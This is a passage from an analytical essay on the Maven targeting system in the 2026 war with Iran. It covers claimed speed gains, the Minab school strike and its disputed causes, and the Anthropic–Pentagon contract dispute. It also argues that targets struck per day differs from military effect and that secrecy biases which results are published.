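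Probasco calls the project "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". Developers released new versions every 90 days and tested them in exercises with the soldiers who would use them. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. The senior officers involved understood AI, military operations and government contracts, and at least 21 companies took part. These findings fit Horowitz's argument well. But the study was designed to explain how the Army built the system, so it was likely to find organisational causes, and it did not compare the unit with a similar one that had a weaker system.

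### Maven in the war on Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS doesn't explain how it arrived at the earlier figure. The first day of a planned campaign is also unusual, because planners can prepare targets and position aircraft and missiles beforehand.

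Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model features, such as answering questions about documents and suggesting courses of action. An unnamed official said language models made targeting five times as fast, in addition to a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements needed to check either number.

The contract dispute shows why a country's lead in models doesn't automatically pass to its armed forces. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by ordering its suppliers to remove Claude. Other leading developers have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he couldn't simply switch to another model, because fitting one into those networks takes a lot of work. If the military replaces Claude and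 somebody releases records from before and after the change, those records could help show how much the choice of model matters.

### The school in Minab

Also on the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

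The deaths and the type of weapon are well documented. The cause is less certain, because the account of it comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to reporters. They named outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, since AI is only one of four factors and the Pentagon has published no finding. The investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by November 26.

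The software's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final call.

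Palantir's statement and the officials' complaint about over-reliance could both be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still recommend a school as a target if its records list the site as something else. A person can then approve that recommendation without having the time or staff to question it.

A stronger language model might not have prevented the strike, because even a perfect reading of an old image describes the site only as it was when the image was taken. This limit follows from Majumdar's argument about missing information. A better system could still flag the image's age or search for newer records. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Commanders apparently think AI can help with checking as well as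 speed, although nobody has published evidence that the new checks work.

### Why targets per day is not military effect

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That number measures activity, and it can rise while the war goes no better. Several things have to keep pace before extra targets help:

strikes on valid targets per day ≤ the smallest of (targets proposed, targets with current intelligence, targets that people can check, targets that the available weapons can hit)

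Suppose a force's software proposes 1,000 targets a day. The force has up-to-date intelligence on 400 of them, enough staff to check 300 and enough weapons to hit 500. It can make at most 300 properly checked strikes a day. A model that proposes 2,000 targets would not raise that limit. Doubling the number of checkers would raise it only to 400, because the force lacks up-to-date intelligence on the other targets.

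Checking limits how fast a force can choose targets, but commanders can raise that limit by checking less. Army leaders hope that firing units will one day make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If a single cell of 20 people had to make them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. More strikes also mean more mistakes, even if the software stays just as accurate. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong thing, a force that makes 100 strikes a day will average one such mistake a day, and a force that makes 1,000 will average ten.

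Firing faster also uses up weapons sooner. A stock of 3,000 missiles lasts 30 days at 100 a day, but only three days at 1,000 a day. That may be worthwhile if the first three days decide the war. Otherwise the force has to wait for factories to make more missiles, which a language model doesn't speed up much.

Meanwhile the opponent adapts by spreading out, hiding, moving more often or building decoys. The most valuable and most exposed targets tend to be hit first, so the thousandth strike usually achieves less than the tenth. Biddle's argument applies most directly here, because a fast targeting system works best against an enemy who stays in the open. Better models might also help find hidden forces or recognise decoys, but an exercise against practice targets can't show whether they do.

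Hitting a valid target may not bring a force closer to its aim, such as making the other government accept terms. To show that a system had a military effect, an evaluation would have to compare results, such as territory, losses or the enemy's remaining ability to fight, with what the same force would have achieved without the system. No public source has made this comparison for Maven in Iran.

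### How secrecy biases the record

Armed forces and their suppliers have reasons to publish good results, and secrecy rules make it easy to withhold the rest. The Air Force released the best tool's score in DASH 3 but no names. CSIS based its article on Maven partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which sells the system. The article suggests that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it includes no measurement of rigour, and the reports about Minab suggest otherwise.

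Failures tend to become public when many people die or when an official talks to a reporter, so the known ones are unusually serious. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the other strikes that day hit the wrong target, or how often a person rejected one of Maven's suggestions. The Minab strike therefore can't establish an error rate of one in 1,000 or show that such errors were common.

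AISI's cyber results are less affected by this bias, because the institute doesn't sell models and reports failures such as GPT-5.6 Sol's alongside successes. For Maven, the most useful figures would be the share of suggestions that people rejected, the average age of the intelligence behind each strike and the share of strikes that later reviews found mistaken. The military could release these totals without revealing how the system works. Until it does, the public has no baseline for judging claims that the next model will win wars faster.
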